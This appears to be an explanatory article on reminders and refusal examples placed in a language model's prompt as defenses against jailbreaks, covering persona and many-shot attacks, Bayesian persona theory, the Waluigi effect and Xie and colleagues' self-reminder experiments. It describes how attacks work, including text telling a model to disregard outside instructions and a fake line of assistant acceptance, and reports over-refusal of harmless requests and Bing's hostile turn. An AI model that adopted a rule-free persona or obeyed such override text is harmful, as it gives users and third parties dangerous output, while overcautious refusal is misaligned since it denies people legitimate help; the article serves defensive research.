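# Reminders and Refusal Examples in the Prompt as Defenses Against Jailbreaks

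## How text in a prompt sets the character a model plays

Reminders and refusal examples are text that people add to a language model's prompt to defend it against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get output the model would normally refuse to give, such as instructions for a crime. Some jailbreaks introduce a character who doesn't object to such requests, and the model then answers as that character. The defenses also work through text in the prompt. A reminder is a sentence or two instructing the model to behave responsibly. A refusal example is a short exchange in which an assistant turns down a harmful request. Neither changes the model, so they take little work to add, but the attacker's text is in the same prompt and may outweigh them.

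### The default speaker

A language model continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including the conversation so far.

Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, a phase called pre-training. To predict how a novel or a forum quarrel continues, a model needs some grasp of the people speaking in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training therefore leaves a model able to produce the speech of a great many characters, real and fictional. The simplest way to turn this model into a chatbot is to give it a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have it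 write the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe one early version that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

In a second phase, post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that helpful and accurate lines from the assistant become more probable and harmful ones less probable. This produces a default character, the safe assistant, which is helpful but refuses harmful requests.

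After post-training, a model can still play characters other than its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and had three models answer the same 240 questions in each role. They concluded that post-training steers a model toward its default character but only loosely tethers it there. The three models were open-weight, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of 2026 may well be more tightly tethered.

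### Describing another speaker, or displaying one

A seeded character is a speaker that the text in the context describes or shows, and that the model may then imitate. Describing the character is the more familiar method. For example, a company that makes a children's game might use the system prompt, the instructions that the operator of a service places at the start of the context, to tell the model that it is a pirate. When a child asks about the weather, the model answers as a pirate would. In one of the models that Lu and colleagues studied, a system prompt was enough to produce the pirate role, even though the model's internal activity in that role was among the least similar to its activity as the default assistant.

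A persona attack is a jailbreak in which the attacker tells the model to speak as a character without rules. Role-play remains effective. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published attacks on eight open-weight models, and the category that includes role-play had one of the two highest average success rates.

A prompt can set a model's character through examples alone, without describing it. If a prompt contains ten questions, each followed by a rhyming answer, and then an eleventh question, the model will probably rhyme too, although nobody has asked it to. Each example question with its answer is a shot, and researchers call the model's ability to pick up a pattern from shots in-context learning. A many-shot attack puts tens or hundreds of shots in which an assistant complies with harmful requests into the context, followed by the real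 request.

The number of shots matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 shots. The model still refused after a handful, but beyond a certain number it gave harmful answers more and more often. The increase followed the same kind of curve as the improvement that extra examples bring on harmless tasks. The rhyming prompt is therefore a close analogy, since the attack appears to rely on the same ability that makes examples useful. The attack also needs a long context. In early 2023 a typical context held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and by the spring of 2024 some models could take in a million.

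### Places and forms for a defense

The table shows a schematic prompt for a cooking website's assistant, in the order the model reads it. A defense can go in any of four places.

| Part of the context | Example | Place for a defense |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The site's instructions: answer questions about cooking | The start |
| Earlier exchanges, if any | A question about rice, with its answer | |
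| Text that the site adds ahead of the message | Nothing, in most cases | Just before the user's message |
| The user's message | A question about bread, or an attack | |
| Text that the site adds to the end of the message | Nothing, in most cases | Just after the user's message |
| Last text before the model writes | A repeated instruction from the site | Right before the reply |
| The reply | The model's answer | |

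The last two places are close together, but text in them appears to come from different sources. Text just after the user's message is still part of the user's turn, so it looks to the model like something the user wrote. Text right before the reply is outside that turn and could be, for example, a second instruction from the operator.

It also matters who controls each part of the prompt. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only the user's message and has no access to the system prompt, as is usual on a public website. The operator can add text before or after that message. In the many-shot attack that Anthropic describes, the whole false dialogue sits inside a single prompt, so hundreds of harmful examples separate the reply from a defense placed at the start or just before the user's message, while a defense in either of the later places comes after all of them.

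Prompt defenses differ in form as well as placement. A reminder states what the assistant is like or what it must do, while a refusal example shows the assistant doing it. Both forms go back to the way people first built chatbots out of pre-trained models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a hidden opening prompt made up of a preamble that sets out what sort of character the chatbot is, followed by sample dialogue in which that character speaks.

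Reminders and refusal examples each have weaknesses. A reminder can cover every harmful request in one sentence, but it works only as far as the model follows instructions, and a persona attack also consists of instructions. It also has to name or imply the good character it is meant to restore, and one theory of early 2023 held that naming a good character invites its opposite. A refusal example contains no instruction that a later one could cancel, but it shows only one case, and the model has to generalize from it to the request at hand. It is also outnumbered in a many-shot attack. If every example counted equally, one refusal among two hundred compliant answers would have very little effect.

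### Measuring attack and defense

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. The safe rate is the share it does not answer. If a model answers 30 out of 100 requests, the attack success rate is 30% and the safe rate is 70%.

Models answer some harmful requests even without a jailbreak. To measure what jailbreaks add, Maple and colleagues put every request to each model twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and had the same automated judge score both answers. On average, 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbreak requests got an unsafe answer, so the jailbreaks added 7.57 percentage points.

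A fair test of a defense likewise runs the attack with and without the defensive text, keeping the model, requests and judge the same. Published success rates are a poor substitute. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the rates originally reported for some attacks, in part because newer models resist attacks that worked on older ones. Comparing a defense tested on a 2026 model with an attack result from 2023 would therefore credit the defense with gains that came from three years of progress in training.

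Test results can also mislead when some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found that some were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. A model does nothing wrong by answering such a question, but the answer counts as a successful attack. A reminder that made the model refuse it would therefore appear to improve safety while only making the model less useful.

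The choice of judge makes the largest difference to an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one attack in two ways. Keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, gave a success rate of 96.0% of requests. A model instructed to check whether the reply was specific and convincing gave a rate of 2.7%. Of the 50 replies the researchers examined, 31 merely repeated the request.

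Keyword matching is especially risky in research on reminders because a reminder can change how a reply begins without changing what it contains. Maple and colleagues point out that some replies open with a refusal or disclaimer and then supply harmful material anyway. A keyword judge would score such a reply as safe.

Even one judge for everything does not guarantee a fair comparison. Let α be the true share of requests on which an attack succeeds, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that the judge will report, on average, is then

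t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of real failures and 16% of other replies for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. A model with a reminder in its context writes differently from the same model without one, so the judge may well make different errors on the two. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

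Attack success rates also have to be compared at the same number of attempts, because a defense that blocks a single attempt may fail when a user keeps trying. If a request succeeds with probability p on one attempt, it succeeds at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 90, that is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, 100 times without a jailbreak, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

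All these precautions still leave out the harm to ordinary users from over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." A model that refused everything, for example, would have an attack success rate of zero.

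Something close to this happens in practice. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defended models with similar attack success rates. Given 1,000 harmless requests that look alarming, one model refused 66% and the other 99%, while the undefended model refused 53%. The test consists of requests that models are known to refuse wrongly, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. They do show that the attack success rate alone does not distinguish the two defenses.

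A model can refuse often and still comply with harmful requests. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between a model's over-refusal and its compliance with harmful requests. The model that refused most often still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Studies of reminders or refusal examples therefore need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and not all of them have.

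### The role-play view

Describing chatbots as characters or speakers can imply more than anyone knows about them. Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to describe what chatbots do in everyday terms without ascribing human traits to the software. In their account, the model continues the text as one would expect of someone who fits the description in the prompt and talks as in the sample dialogue. The conversation soon extends or overwrites the short opening description, so a user can lead a chatbot, deliberately or not, into a part that its designers never intended.

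They add that a model is more like a performer in improvised theater than an actor who has studied a single part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, many characters fit the text at any point in a conversation, and each new line rules some out. On this view, an attack or a defense makes some characters more likely and others less likely, rather than switching the model completely from one character to another.

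Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models fresh from pre-training, and they said it was unclear how far their account applies after later training. This matters because nearly all the models that people attack and defend have been through post-training. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to these models. In their persona selection model, post-training leaves a range of possible assistants, some more probable than others, and the context still changes their probabilities. On this view, a many-shot attack works as overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with every request.

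The character account leaves open what a language model is. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters exist as distinct things inside the network. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a model with alien aims that only acts as the assistant to a neutral engine that simulates the assistant, and they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the characters explain. The many-shot attack can also be described more simply, without characters, as the model continuing a pattern, as it does with the rhymes. Anthropic's curves fit that description just as well. The two accounts predict different effects for a short text that gives little evidence of a pattern but much information about the speaker, such as a single sentence reminding the model who it is.

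## Early 2023: theories of how a prompt selects a character

On the role-play view, each new line of text makes some speakers more likely and others less likely. To predict whether a reminder will stop an attack, one also needs to know how large these changes are. The theories of early 2023 offered a way to calculate this, building on an older idea about how models learn from examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats pre-training text as a mixture from hidden sources. A model trained on such a mixture has to infer from the prompt which source it is continuing, and in-context learning results from that inference. If the hidden sources are speakers, then an attack and a defense are competing evidence about who is speaking.

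### Odds between two speakers

Suppose that only two speakers are possible, the safe assistant (A) and a harmful character (H), and let x stand for the text in the context. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can then take this form:

P(A | x) / P(H | x) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | H)]

P(A) and P(H) are the probabilities of the two speakers before the model reads the context. Their ratio is the prior odds, which post-training presumably makes very large. P(x | A) is the probability that the safe assistant would produce the text x, and P(x | H) is the same for the harmful character. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the text favors one speaker over the other. The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds after the model has read the text. If the context consists of separate shots that are independent evidence,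 each shot multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the safe assistant and that each harmful shot divides those odds by 1.05. After n harmful shots the odds are 1,000 / 1.05ⁿ, so they become even after about 142 shots. If the prompt also contains twenty refusal examples, each as strong as one harmful shot but pointing the other way, they cancel twenty harmful shots, and the odds become even after about 162.

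| Harmful shots | Chance of the harmful character | The same, with 20 refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 4.7% |
| 142 | 50.5% | 27.8% |
| 162 | 73.0% | 50.5% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 86.7% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The refusals make a real difference in the middle of the table but almost none at the bottom, so an attacker with room for 256 shots can ignore them. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) gives the general result that, as examples accumulate, a Bayesian learner puts all its probability on the task that best explains them. The prior odds determine how many examples this takes, but no finite prior prevents it.

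The example depends heavily on the assumption that refusals and harmful shots carry equal weight. A character that complies with everything would hardly ever refuse, so a refusal might be much stronger evidence than a factor of 1.05 suggests. If the safe assistant were 100 times as likely to refuse as the harmful character, one refusal would cancel about 94 harmful shots at 1.05 each. But a safe assistant would hardly ever comply with a harmful request, so a harmful shot should also count for far more than 1.05. A factor so close to one makes sense only if the model partly discounts the shots, perhaps because a user could have typed them, and it might discount refusal examples for the same reason.

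Another assumption is that the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Anthropic's 2024 measurements followed a power law, not the curve in the table, so *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps Bayes' rule but discounts evidence as examples accumulate.

### What a protective prompt can guarantee

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into theorems. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then split the model's probability distribution over text, P, into two components:

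P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A prompt updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋.

Their main theorem needs two conditions. First, P₋ must stay bad whatever prompt it reads, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also remain distinguishable: when P₋ writes the text, each sentence must add at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, however much text has gone before. Under these conditions there is always a prompt that brings the model's average score to within ε of γ, and its length in sentences need be no more than

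L = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof builds the prompt out of text from P₋. After n such sentences, the log likelihood ratio is more than βn on average, so at least one sequence of n sentences must have a ratio that high. For a large enough n, the likelihood ratio outweighs the prior odds of (1 − α)/α, and the whole model then behaves almost exactly like P₋. The invented example works the same way, with shots in place of sentences. There, β is log 1.05, or about 0.049, and log 1/α is about 6.9, so dividing log 1/α by β gives about 142 shots.

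L depends on α only logarithmically, so training that makes bad behavior rarer gives limited protection. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer adds only 13.8/β sentences to L. The theorem would not apply if α were exactly zero, but Wolf and colleagues argue that realistic training weakens bad behavior without removing it.

A second theorem deals with a protective prompt at the start of the context. It requires P₊ and P₋ not to differ too much, so that no sentence of good behavior counts for more than a certain amount on average. Let |s₀| be the length of the protective prompt in sentences. With probability 1 − δ, an attack of the following length is enough:

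L + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

Here β′ is the most that a sentence of well-behaved text adds, on average, to the evidence for P₊, and σ limits how much the evidence varies. For long prompts, the term with |s₀| outgrows the one with the square root, so the attack's length grows in proportion to the protection's. The same was true in the invented example, where twenty refusals meant the attacker needed twenty more shots, but the rate is now β′/β instead of one for one.

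Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2 13B chat, a small model from 2023, on the behavior they call agreeableness. They found β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. With δ at 0.1, a protective prompt of ten sentences would add about 20 sentences to the length at which the formula guarantees that some attack exists. A much shorter attack may also work, so the formula puts an upper limit on the protection an operator can count on but doesn't guarantee any protection. In the experiment, the model's default protective prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence.

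The estimates are also far from the invented numbers. A β of 20 means a typical sentence multiplies the odds by several hundred million, and the chat model changed its behavior after about three sentences. Anthropic's many-shot attack, by contrast, failed with a handful of examples. The two results need not conflict. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the real components of a model, so they used a copy they had trained on disagreeable statements as a stand-in for P₋, and they measured what the model wrote about itself rather than whether it complied with harmful requests. Still, the theory is consistent with an attack of either three sentences or three hundred, so an operator can find out which to expect only by measuring.

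An attack is harder in a conversation than in a single prompt. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a racist statement and gets a refusal. That refusal stays in the context as evidence for P₊, which the attacker then has to outweigh. They prove that the total amount of adversarial text needed grows with the length of the model's own good replies. The model's refusals in effect serve as refusal examples, which suggests that an operator could write some in advance. This may also explain why many-shot attackers put the whole false dialogue into one message, since the model then gets no chance to answer until the end.

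The growth in proportion to length gives better protection than some alternatives. For instance, an operator could have the model write n replies and show only the best-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues prove that the attack then needs only (log n)/β more sentences, or 6.9/β for a thousand replies.

### Where real models may differ

The theorems assume that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. In practice, a fiftieth hostile sentence may add little to the first forty-nine. Wolf and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix by letting the evidence from each sentence shrink as a power of the length of the text. If the exponent is one half, for example, an attacker needs four times as much text to gather twice the evidence, but the attack still succeeds eventually. If the evidence shrank fast enough for its total to stay below some ceiling, however, a model with a small enough α could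 resist the attack indefinitely. The context window (the most text a model can read at once) also limits the attack. Wolf and colleagues suggest that short windows could serve as a guardrail, though windows have grown enormously since they wrote.

Another assumption is that models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with synthetic data in which order carries no information, as with repeated coin tosses. A Bayesian learner should make the same prediction for the next toss and a much later one, when averaged over its own guesses for the tosses between. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some tests. Their predictions held steady over short sequences but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt isn't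 Bayesian, and that a model may reach different answers when the same evidence is reordered. Their data didn't involve characters or refusals, and the models are old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a reminder works equally well anywhere in the prompt.

The theorem about protective prompts also requires the protective text to be a typical sample of what P₊ would write. A refusal example comes close to this. A reminder fits less well, because it is an instruction to the assistant rather than text the assistant might produce. Post-training teaches a model to obey an operator's instructions, so one sentence could have far more influence than its value as evidence would suggest. The same holds for an attacker's instructions, to the extent that the model obeys users.

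Finally, a mixture of speakers may be the wrong description of a model, but Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar pessimistic conclusion without it in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, the wording that asks about it. An attacker may change only the query. They assume that a safety-trained model can still produce harmful explanations of the concept, and prove that some query will then bring one out. Both proofs depend on harmful text remaining possible after training, and neither shows that an attacker with limited time would find the prompt.

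### The Waluigi argument

Wolf and colleagues credit the idea of a model as a blend of personas partly to Cleo Nardo. Nardo had drawn a more alarming conclusion from it in early 2023, arguing that text describing a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.

The argument is that once a prompt has specified a character, specifying the opposite character takes very little more information. An assistant who is honest, courteous and careful about the law is complicated to pick out from all the speakers in the training text, but its opposite has the same list of traits with the values flipped. Opposites also appear together in the training text. Stories with a hero usually have a villain, and characters under strict rules often rebel. Outside fiction, a notice in an office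 kitchen that forbids taking other people's lunches suggests that somebody has been taking them.

A description that fits two speakers equally well leaves the odds between them unchanged, but it can make both more likely relative to a third. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 90% probability to an ordinary, harmless speaker, 9% to a virtuous assistant and 1% to a rebel who only pretends to be virtuous. A prompt full of praise for the assistant's virtue is ten times as likely to come before either of the last two as before the ordinary speaker. The prompt raises the virtuous assistant's probability to about 47%, as the operator wanted, but it also raises the rebel's to about 5%, which makes harm more likely.

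Nardo also claimed that a switch to the bad character is hard to reverse. A villain may behave well for a long time as a disguise, so good behavior is only weak evidence that the character is good. A good character has hardly any reason to behave badly, so one openly harmful reply is close to proof that the character is bad. The odds of the bad character therefore fall more slowly after good replies than they rise after a harmful one. Nardo pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile toward users in published conversations from early 2023 and did not become friendly again.

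Together, the two claims suggest that reminders are risky. A reminder that praises the assistant's virtue, or lists what it must never do, should make the model more likely to play a rebellious character. If the attacker has already obtained a harmful reply, or has written some into the context, a later reminder should come too late to help. Refusal examples should work slightly better because they describe no traits and state no rules, but they don't rule out a villain posing as a good assistant, who would write the same refusals.

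### Replies to it

Critics first objected to the idea that a long conversation must end in a switch. If the good character is always polite, the disguised one is polite half the time, and both are equally likely at the start, then each polite line doubles the odds in favor of the good character. After ten polite lines, the odds are 1,024 to 1. The chance of ever seeing a rude line never exceeds one half, however long the conversation lasts. Nardo accepted that the switch isn't inevitable.

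One answer to this relies on the model's limited memory. If the model can read only the last ten lines, the chance that the speaker is the disguised character never falls below 1 in 1,025, and each new line has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. If the character stays rude once exposed, a long enough conversation will end up permanently rude. But with a window of 100 lines, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰, which is negligible. The longer windows of later models therefore weaken this version of the argument, unless models are bad at adding up many small pieces of evidence.

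Other critics questioned whether the jump goes only one way. Fiction has plenty of good characters who pretend to be bad, so a harmful reply need not rule out a good speaker. Nardo replied that such a double agent would still hand over the forbidden information, which is what matters to anyone defending a chatbot. A related objection, harder to answer, is that post-training can show a model many conversations in which an assistant stays helpful or corrects itself after a slip. The model may then learn that story conventions don't apply to assistants. One user reported that in an informal trial, ChatGPT gave a single harmful answer under a persona attack and then went back to refusing.

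The three-speaker example also looks different after post-training. If the safe assistant already has 99.9% of the probability and the rebel has 0.1%, the other speakers have almost none left to lose, so a description that fits the assistant and the rebel equally well leaves the rebel at about 0.1%. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* raises a different doubt, about properties that are simple and already present in the training data. It argues that training a model toward such a property should not make the opposite easier to bring out if the data also contain the opposite. Politeness may well be such a property, because it is easy to ask for a rude speaker without first describing a polite one.

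The most developed defense of Nardo's first claim came later, in Lee, Kondor and Ngo's *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The paper describes a model as several components whose probabilities are multiplied together, each raised to a power that serves as its weight, whereas Wolf and colleagues add the components. Lee and colleagues prove that if someone increases the weight of a benevolent component while the model's overall behavior stays close to what it was, the weight of some opposed component must rise to cancel the change. But an operator who adds a reminder wants the model's behavior under attack to change, and where it changes freely, the theorem doesn't require an opposed component to grow. They also prove that first bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it can reduce bad behavior more than reinforcing the good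 one alone. They caution that their personas are names for parts of a probability model, which may not match anything identifiable inside a real network.

The Waluigi argument is therefore strongest for a model that has only been pre-trained, which can respond to a description in the voice of many other characters. For a chatbot that refuses by default, the argument depends on the untested assumption that plausible rebellious characters are still likely enough after post-training to matter.

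### Three questions for experiments

If the amount of evidence in the prompt decides whether an attack succeeds, each additional refusal example should raise the number of harmful shots an attack needs by a similar amount, and a long enough attack should overcome any fixed defense. An experimenter can test this by varying the number of refusal examples and the number of harmful shots separately.

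In the simple Bayesian account, the position of the refusals doesn't matter, because the product of the likelihood ratios is the same in any order. Twenty refusals should therefore protect equally well whether they come before or after the harmful shots. If the same words work much better in one place than another, the account is at least incomplete.

One reminder may suffice because the safe assistant is the trained default. After 256 harmful shots in the invented example, the odds against the safe assistant are about 266 to 1, and a single sentence would need the weight of roughly 115 refusal examples to make the odds even. That much weight would be surprising if the sentence were ordinary evidence, but less so if post-training had made the assistant so easy to recover that a short cue is enough. In that case, the same sentence should do much less for a model that has only been pre-trained.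 On Nardo's theory, however, the reminder could leave the operator worse off than no reminder.

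## 2023: the first reminders and the first refusal examples

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reminders in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They put a short note before and after each jailbreak telling ChatGPT to be responsible, and the attack success rate fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. Nardo's argument suggests the rate should not have fallen, because reminders would make a rebellious character more likely. In October, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, which proposed showing the model a few refusals instead, a method they named In-Context Defense. Researchers were still comparing new defenses with both methods in late 2026.

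### A note on either side of the message

Xie and colleagues took the term "self-reminder" from psychology, where it means a cue that people use to keep themselves to an intended behavior, such as a note on the fridge door. The design follows more from their observation that many jailbreaks tell ChatGPT it has entered a special mode or become someone else, and the model then writes accordingly. They reasoned that if text in a prompt can set the mode, the operator can set one too, at the outermost level of the prompt, with the attack inside it. This is close to the role-play view, although they describe it in terms of human self-control. They do not say what the reminder changes in the model's processing.

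The first part of the self-reminder instructs ChatGPT to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content, and to answer the following query responsibly. The user's message comes next, followed by a second part that begins with "Remember" and repeats the main instruction. The two parts total about 40 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Xie and colleagues call the wrapper a system prompt, but its text is placed just before and after the user's message.

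### The jailbreaks and the judge

The jailbreaks came from a public website that listed 76. Xie and colleagues dropped two that needed manual editing for each task, then kept only those that succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. That left 58, which they combined with ten harmful requests to make 580 test prompts. All but one of the 58 introduce a character who is exempt from the usual rules, so the test covers almost only persona attacks.

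The prompts were selected because they already worked on this model, so jailbreaks in general would have succeeded less than 67% of the time. The comparison is still fair, since the same prompts were tested with and without the reminder.

Five of the requests are for misinformation, such as a text on the benefits of eating glass. The other five, which Xie and colleagues call toxic, include requests for a phishing email and a blackmail letter.

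Two automated checks scored each reply, and a person decided when they disagreed. The first tested for a word that the harmful request had asked the model to begin its answer with, which a refusal would normally lack. The second used ChatGPT to classify the reply. In the *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, Xie and colleagues compare the checks with hand labels for 200 replies from ChatGPT without the reminder and 200 with it. The checks agreed on about 90% of replies in each group, and when they agreed they were right 98.32% of the time without the reminder and 98.89% with it. Because accuracy was similar in both groups, scoring errors are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

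The judging method has two weaknesses. First, asking for a special first word changes the attack, and on a sample of the prompts this made the reminder look somewhat more effective. The reminder lowered the success rate by 49 percentage points with the extra word (from 68.89% to 19.63%) and by 44 points without it (from 65.74% to 22.04%). Xie and colleagues consider the difference too small to affect their conclusions, which seems right. Second, the classifier's definition of harm was too broad in places. For one misinformation request, it was told to look for "news on China," which a harmless reply could contain.

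### Results on four models

Xie and colleagues ran the test five times on each of four models. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the factor by which the reminder reduced the odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 20.00% | 4.65% | 5.1 |
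| Vicuna 13B | 86.69% | 69.62% | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 14.17% | 4.97% | 3.2 |

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it from the original Llama without emphasizing safety. Xie and colleagues conclude from its small improvement that a reminder can only remind a model of values it has already learned. This fits the idea that the safe assistant is a trained default that a short cue can restore.

A later study, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compared the internal activity of 18 pairs of models before and after post-training. The activity already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before post-training, and post-training strengthened the computation that turns this distinction into a refusal. A model that lacks such training may detect that a request is harmful but have no strong tendency to refuse for a reminder to activate.

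Vicuna's result is less clear in terms of odds, however. The reminder divided the odds of compliance by 2.8 for Vicuna and by 3.2 for Llama 2, which had a good deal of safety training. Vicuna still answered most of the requests because it started much closer to certain compliance. These factors are rough, since they come from averages over 580 very different prompts, but they don't show a sharp difference between models with a safe default and models without one. Vicuna also had some post-training as a chatbot, so its result doesn't show what a reminder would do to a purely pre-trained model.

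Attacks succeeded more often with misinformation requests than with toxic ones. On ChatGPT, the reminder cut the average success rate from 80% to 24% for the five misinformation requests, and from 54% to 14% for the toxic requests. With the reminder, GPT-4 gave harmful answers only to misinformation requests. Xie and colleagues suggest that developers may have given more attention to openly harmful requests during training, and that words like "blackmail" make such requests easy to recognize. If so, a reminder to be responsible would help most with the kinds of requests the model has already been clearly trained to refuse.

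Jailbreaks were harder to stop when they gave very detailed instructions with a specific goal, or when they told the model not to give the kind of reply that a reminder tends to produce.

### Placement, tone and wording

Xie and colleagues tested each half of the reminder alone on ChatGPT to see whether both were necessary. Each half lowered the attack success rate, but less than both together, and the first half protected better than the second. They suggest the first half worked better because training prompts often begin by stating who the assistant is, so a model may take its role from the beginning of a prompt.

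Under the simple Bayesian account, a reminder should have the same effect wherever it appears, so the difference between the halves is evidence against that account. But their wording could explain the difference, since the first half also asks for a responsible answer and the second only repeats the rule. The full wrapper's advantage could likewise come from repetition rather than from enclosing the attack.

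The reminder's tone mattered less. A version that warned ChatGPT and one that praised it both worked about as well as the plain reminder, with the praising version slightly ahead. Under Nardo's theory, praising the assistant's virtue should make it more likely to turn into a villain. ChatGPT in 2023 showed no sign of this, at least in single replies to persona attacks.

The reminder's wording could still be improved. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write five new reminders, and all of them lowered the attack success rate. They then built an automatic procedure in which GPT-4 looked at five attacks that had succeeded despite a reminder, proposed reasons for the failures, and rewrote the reminder, up to ten times for each starting version. The procedure used a separate set of 37 jailbreaks and ten requests to avoid fitting the reminders to the test prompts. The best reminder it found worked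 better than the handwritten one, so the handwritten version's 19.34% attack success rate is probably not the lowest a reminder could have reached on that model. The new reminder was nearly as short and made much the same points, but its instructions to refuse were more explicit.

### An attacker who expects the reminder

An attacker who knows about the reminder can try to cancel it. Xie and colleagues wrote two such attacks, which surrounded the jailbreak with instructions to disregard any text outside them. The reminder still gave most of its protection, but the two attacks had different success rates even though their instructions meant much the same. This is worrying because a real attacker could try hundreds of phrasings and keep the best one. The experiment shows that the first obvious countermeasure fails, but others might still work.

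A test on private information found a clearer weakness in the reminder. Xie and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of emails from the bankrupt energy company. For addresses at Enron's own domain, an ordinary jailbreak got ChatGPT to give an address 62.60% of the time, and the reminder reduced this to 21.00%. A second attack added a false line in which the assistant had already accepted its new role. It succeeded 93.20% of the time without the reminder and 80.00% with it.

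Xie and colleagues suspect that the false acceptance weakened the reminder. If so, a single invented line from the assistant could undo most of the protection that the two notes provide. The two attacks differ in other ways, though, so the line may not be the whole explanation. The line works like one shot in a many-shot attack because it gives an example of harmful behavior, while the reminder only describes good behavior. The result was an early reason to expect reminders to be less effective against attacks made of examples.

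### The effect on harmless requests

On twelve standard language tasks, ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it. With the reminder, it was a little better at recognizing paraphrases (a score of 82.64 against 79.88) and worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral (69.03% correct against 72.90%). Xie and colleagues attributed the drop to caution, because ChatGPT seemed to reason more and choose the neutral answer more often with the reminder.

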